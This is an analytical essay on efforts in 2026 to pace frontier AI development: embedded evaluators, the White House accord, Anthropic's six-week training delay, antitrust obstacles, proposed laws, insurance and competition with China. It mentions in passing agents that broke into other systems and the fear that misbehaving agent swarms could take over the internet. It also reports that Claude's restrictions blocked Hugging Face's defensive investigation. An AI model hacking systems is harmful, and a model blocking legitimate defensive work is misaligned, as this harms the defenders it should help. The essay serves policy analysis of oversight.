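On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He feared that progress would outrun people's ability to control it because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also thought that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. If they all did, one company's accident would lead to caution everywhere, but a company that hadn't had the accident itself would have less reason to be cautious.

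Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. In September, Anthropic committed unconditionally only to the first step, which wouldn't slow it down directly. The other two needed cooperation from others, and Amodei noted that some forms of it would face legal obstacles.

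In reply, Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, also expressed support, while President Trump was sceptical, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Altman's matching promise comes closest in this record to Axelrod's tit for tat, though it was an easy move to copy. The evaluators matter mainly because they could make more demanding promises checkable, by shortening the time a company could race in secret. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

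### What the evaluators got

Anthropic had partly carried out its promise by mid-October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to those without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

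SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks and another of Anthropic's evaluators, was reviewing only one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so a strict evaluator may worry about losing access.

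OpenAI had promised a similar arrangement, as UA.News noted in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. After Amodei's second essay in November, the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised both companies' commitments but thought they had not been fully carried out. In his view, the companies let evaluators in but didn't give them the full access of employees, partly to keep intellectual property secret. Castellón's irrigators didn't have this problem, because their guards learned nothing of commercial value by watching the canal.

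### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls on what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team to check that these controls work;
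- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also set no limit on the pace of development. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

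Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could presumably satisfy it with an evaluator who needs permission to publish. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and wrote that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law. Regular meetings could help, since talking raised cooperation in laboratory experiments. But the players in those experiments discussed how much each would contribute, and no company agreed in the accord to slow down.

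### A delay that nobody matched

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training. He said Anthropic would use the time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Amodei said that no specific incident had caused the delay.

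Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It was also holding back general release of some models until it could detect misuse better, and had delayed full internal use of one advanced model. It would not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable during the first 14 days after training it.

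How much Anthropic gave up is uncertain. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. But it continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time. And if a new generation of models normally takes six months, a single six-week delay reduces average speed over that generation by about 19 percent, compared with 50 percent for a firm that paces in Fudenberg and Koh's example.

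Anthropic had held back before. Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld its Mythos model from release between February and June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. That was longer than six weeks, but withholding a finished model is less likely to slow work on the next one than delaying a training run, because the company can still use the unreleased model in its own research.

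No rival had announced a matching delay by early December. OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours after Amodei's essay, calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Amodei wanted Congress to impose limits, whereas OpenAI's plan, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, included no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement. According to Freedom Bunker, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last of them on 18 November. The releases don't show whether Google would slow its next training run, because it must have trained those models earlier. Rivals had also had only a few days to respond to the essay, though Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in October.

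Even so, fewer companies took the steps that required a greater sacrifice. Six signed the accord, two promised embedded evaluators, and one delayed a training run.

### Why a company might slow down alone

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't predict Anthropic's delay, and the assurance game predicts it only if Anthropic expected others to follow. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader would slow down alone for a while if the effective hazard were above 1. A constant hazard of 1 means a 63 percent chance of disaster within one time unit. Amodei may have thought the danger was that high, or he may have cared about people outside the company.

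Self-interest could also explain this restraint. Better security protects Anthropic's weights from theft, and a better-aligned model is a better product. Restraint can also attract staff. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Rivals then take more interest in those practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In Olson's terms, the recruits are a selective incentive, because a company that holds back gets something its rivals don't. If the incentive is large enough, holding back leaves the company no worse off.

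Tech Trenches suspects that the delay was for publicity. Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before the essay, and its share price rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. The blogger admits that the essay may not explain the rise, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. He adds that Anthropic continued to release products, including two new models on 9 November. But Anthropic had first disclosed the delay on 26 October in its list of risks for investors, where it also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in such a document can lead to legal trouble, so even he believes that Anthropic delayed something.

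Critics have also accused Anthropic of wanting regulation that would protect it from competitors. A voluntary delay would make its requests to Congress look more sincere, and if Congress agreed, Anthropic's rivals would have to slow down too. Protection from competitors may be part of the motive, but a company that honestly feared a race would ask for much the same regulation.

Fear of liability explains the pauses after accidents better than it explains the November delay. A company whose agents have already broken into other people's systems needs to show that it reacted with reasonable care. Anthropic might want to be able to show the same if its next model does harm, but nobody has produced direct evidence that this influenced the decision to delay.

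These motives would be easier to tell apart if restraint did more damage to Anthropic's business. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it did so while a rival was taking its customers, publicity would be a much less convincing explanation. Outsiders would also need to know that the delay was real. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. METR's six employees might see when it begins, if their access extends that far.

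## What could bind competing AI developers

AI developers can bind each other only if someone can detect a breach and someone has the power and motive to punish it. The villagers Ostrom studied handled both detection and punishment themselves. American AI companies would find that hard, because a court might punish them for keeping the agreement.

### An agreement among the companies

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels since 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others under a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could put a pacing agreement between AI developers in the first group, as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing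 to hold back their products.

An agreement between AI developers to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks companies would face less legal risk if they agreed to fund safety research together and each set its own timetable, but that arrangement wouldn't commit any of them to slowing down.

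American unions once faced the same antitrust problem, since workers who agree on a shorter day are also limiting output. In 1908 the Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act to a hatters' union that had organized a boycott. Congress responded in 1914 by giving unions an exemption that AI companies lack. It declared that human labour is not an article of commerce, although courts read the exemption narrowly for years afterwards.

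Courts also refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so if one company broke the agreement, the others couldn't sue and could only threaten to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, pacing was worth 0.4 to each firm and racing was worth 0.345. If joint pacing carried an expected legal cost of more than 0.055, or 14 percent of its value, both firms would rather race. That cost could be large, because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

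### The Buist suit

One such case is Buist v. Anthropic, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's xAI. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that this will make paid subscriptions less valuable. They date most of the agreement to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

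The plaintiffs don't claim that racing is safe. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if companies controlled its safety through private agreements. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* adds that the plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

No court has found that the four companies agreed to anything. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs need facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behavior by competitors isn't enough. Executives praising the same essay on the same day doesn't clearly show that they promised each other anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some training, which the plaintiffs could cite. But OpenAI said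 it had paused without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, which suggests it wasn't acting on an agreement.

Even a weak suit may discourage companies from making a firmer agreement, since their lawyers now know that somebody will sue.

### The argument over an exemption

Amodei had expected legal trouble. In September he asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware.

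Most antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. Several argue that existing law can already distinguish narrow safety cooperation from a cartel. One suggests working through a standard-setting body, while another warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many would welcome guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge their proposed plan. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

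By contrast, an article in Lawfare argues that real and imagined legal risks discourage AI companies from working together on safety, and that the problem is worst for a coordinated pause, which Anthropic has offered to join. Existing law protects such cooperation only partly. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives registered joint research ventures the more lenient antitrust test and limits damages to actual losses, but Congress wrote it to encourage development, so it is a poor fit for a slowdown.

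The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of cooperation. Companies that share test results or incident reports probably have little to fear from existing law. A joint limit on training is much closer to the agreement the engineers lost over in 1978, and one of the Chamber's own experts thought that ruling might stop agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. A review letter wouldn't help much with such a limit, because private plaintiffs could still sue. The argument that developers don't need an exemption is therefore convincing for shared research but weak for pacing.

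An exemption would remove the penalty for keeping the agreement, but a company would still be free to leave because the exemption would not penalize breaking it.

### The laws already in force

A statute could punish a company that had never agreed to anything, a power the South London drapers lacked. Existing laws don't use this power to limit how fast companies develop AI. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers more open about their safety procedures and tests. California's law also requires developers to report serious incidents, and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

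The European Union's AI Act has heavier penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the models' risks if they sell in Europe, wherever they are based, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. But the Act does not limit how fast companies develop AI, and it has less power over a model that a company uses only for its own research.

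### What Amodei asked Congress for

In June, Amodei wanted rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory testing and government power to block a release. On 30 November he went further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describe five rules:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
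- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Each company would have to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
- The government could block training or deployment if a model passed a capability threshold and its safeguards hadn't kept up.

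Federal rules would be a minimum, so states could be stricter. A company that obeyed the rules could still face lawsuits over harm it caused. Amodei argued that voluntary commitments weren't enough because a single company that abandoned them could endanger everyone. Like the Staffordshire potters, he asked for a law that would bind his own firm.

The waiting period is meant to limit how fast AI can improve AI. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The following models take 90 days, 45 days, 22.5 days and so on, so in theory the company could build an unlimited number of generations within 360 days. If each model has to wait 90 days before working on its successor, the company can build at most about four generations a year, however fast the models work. A 60-day wait allows about six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic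 has adopted for itself allows 26. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could get longer.

This limits the number of steps but not their size. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Anthropic's own wait also exempts safety research, according to Freedom Bunker. If the law did the same, an inspector would have to decide whether an experiment was making models safer or more capable, and many experiments do both.

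The rule on capability thresholds could limit the size of the steps, but someone would have to judge how dangerous a model is. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to do this reliably. They fear that companies would carry on much as before with "a stamp of approval". Relying on this judgment seems to be the plan's most serious weakness. The Factory Acts began to work when an inspector could check them with a clock, and of the five rules, only the waiting period is nearly that easy to check. Even then, the inspector would need usage records to show which model had done the work.

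### OpenAI's limits and a proposed ban

OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI abilities would start by tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures with its own code, so outsiders can't check them.

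In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had also called for common measurements and incident reports, with the United States taking the lead. Common measurements would make a breach easier to identify. But the November plan names no enforcer, so a company that exceeded a limit would face no stated penalty.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Under a total ban, regulators wouldn't have to judge whether each new safeguard was good enough, but they would still have to decide which systems were too capable.

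### Prospects in Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders have backed calls for legislation, but that the White House may be hostile. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

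Some opponents expect a slow bureaucracy. The investor David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries do well under safety rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has a better objection, which is that Amodei gives a regulator great power but says nothing in the November essay about controlling it. Amodei did ask in June for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a bill that let officials stop a training run would need such protection.

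Anthropic's lobbying may matter as much as its essays. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's plan but says the company has supported only one federal bill. By his account, that bill was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has promised to make his five rules one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing that promise by writing a strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

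The US government may not have to wait for Congress. AI Futures has argued that the executive branch could already require American companies to pace their AI development, with little preparation. That would help only if the president wanted to do it.

### Inspectors

Evaluators embedded in AI companies could tell a regulator what the companies are doing internally. In September, Amodei compared them with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A company can admit them without consulting its competitors, so they raise few antitrust problems.

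Evaluators of AI developers lack the powers of a bank supervisor, whose agency can fine a bank or restrict its business. METR can report what it sees at Anthropic but can't stop a training run. Evaluators may also hesitate to criticize a developer that pays them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, a report that led Anthropic to end the contract would cost Accenture $200 million a year. A public agency could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers, which would make the evaluators less afraid of offending any one company.

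Developers could also pause together when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Under a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, other developers would be told about the failure, and all of them would pause related work until they had adequate precautions. Companies could do this voluntarily, under a signed agreement, through a shared auditor, or because the law requires it.

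A company has more reason to report a failed test if every company then has to pause. In the earlier example of permanent speeds, a firm's payoff fell from 0.345 to 0.256 if it stopped racing alone, but rose to 0.4 if its rival stopped too. A company could still gain more by hiding the result and racing while the others knew nothing, so someone else should run the test. The leader's model will usually fail first, and companies far behind would resent stopping for a danger they hadn't reached. A rule could let them continue until they were a fixed distance below the level at which the leader's model failed.

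### Insurers

If the law required every frontier developer to have insurance, insurers could charge careless companies more, and a company that nobody would insure would have to stop development. Insurers would have a motive to look for carelessness because their own money would be at stake.

Every American nuclear reactor operator must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. Each can owe more than $150 million per reactor, so each has a financial reason to care how its competitors run their plants. Askell and colleagues would call this a shared downside. A similar fund for AI could give developers a reason to report each other.

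Insurance works less well for the disasters that Amodei fears most. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion does something that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion a year. Insurers couldn't pay $10 trillion either, and they have few past accidents on which to base a premium. Compulsory insurance would be more useful for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, or somewhat larger ones, but insurers would still need inspectors.

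### Rivals in China

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to race, and Trump has used this as an argument for lighter rules. In his November essay, Amodei estimated that the leading American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American companies halved their speed while Chinese developers kept to the old American pace, a six-month lead would last a year and a twelve-month lead two years.

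The American companies' six-month lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on American progress. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of copying Claude. If half of Chinese progress comes from following American models, halving the speed of the American companies would slow Chinese progress by a quarter, and the lead would last two years. Nobody has good figures for this, but a slowdown in one country could also slow the other.

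Amodei's answer is to slow China as well. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting American data centres remotely, and protect model weights and research secrets. This would give American companies more time to be careful, but it also gives China a reason to see pacing as a way to hold it back. According to Tom's Hardware, the state newspaper China Daily called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

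Export controls could also be useful in a negotiation. If the United States has already stopped all chip exports to China, it can't threaten to stop them in response to a breach, but it can offer to relax the controls if China accepts inspections. Amodei wants to keep the controls while negotiating, which leaves less room for such an offer.

The two countries would have to verify different things depending on what they limited. Holland & Knight lists three possible limits from Amodei's September essay: the computing power that companies use, how they structure training runs, and their use of AI to improve AI. Computing power is the easiest to check, because large data centres need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. The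 use of AI to improve AI would be the hardest to check, because inspectors would need to see a company's internal records, which a rival state would also want.

No court could punish either country for a breach. The other country could respond only by racing again or imposing sanctions, so an agreement between them would depend on repeated dealings and on detecting breaches quickly. So far they have an incident hotline, which Amodei welcomed. It could help one side explain an accident before the other treated it as a breach, but it relies on each side to report its own accidents.

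### Whether pacing is a cartel

An article in The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel. Leading AI companies lose money partly because they spend so much to keep up with each other, and a joint slowdown would let them spend less without fear that a rival would overtake them. Rules would also burden newcomers that can't afford the lawyers. The article compares embedded evaluators to the published railway rates of the nineteenth century, which helped railway cartels catch members that secretly undercut the rest.

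The comparison is good because inspection makes both harmful and useful agreements easier to keep. The point about money is also sound. If two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up with each other, agreeing to halve that spending saves each of them $5 billion whether or not AI is dangerous. Their support for pacing is therefore poor evidence of danger.

But a cartel chooses its own limits to keep prices up, whereas under Amodei's plan, public officials could stop Anthropic's training, injured people could still sue it, and companies could go on competing on price with the models they had. A capability limit would also restrain the leader first, letting rivals catch up until they reached the same limit. The June proposal applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so it would not affect most start-ups, and a newcomer that could pay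 for a frontier training run could probably pay the legal costs too. These replies hold for a law with public enforcement, but they are much weaker for a private agreement or for a bill like the October draft that Bullock described.

If the danger is real, a slowdown benefits the people whom a disaster would have harmed. It also benefits companies that save on training. But subscribers get better models later, and some patients may wait longer for a treatment. Safeguards can also leave defenders with less help. The American Conservative says that Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model, to investigate the July attack because Claude's restrictions blocked the work.

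The greatest difference between a private agreement and a law is who gets a say. In a private agreement, a few executives decide for their customers and for everyone else at risk. A law at least gives American voters some control, because they can change the limit or replace the people who set it. Congress isn't accountable to people in other countries, though they would share the danger and the delay.
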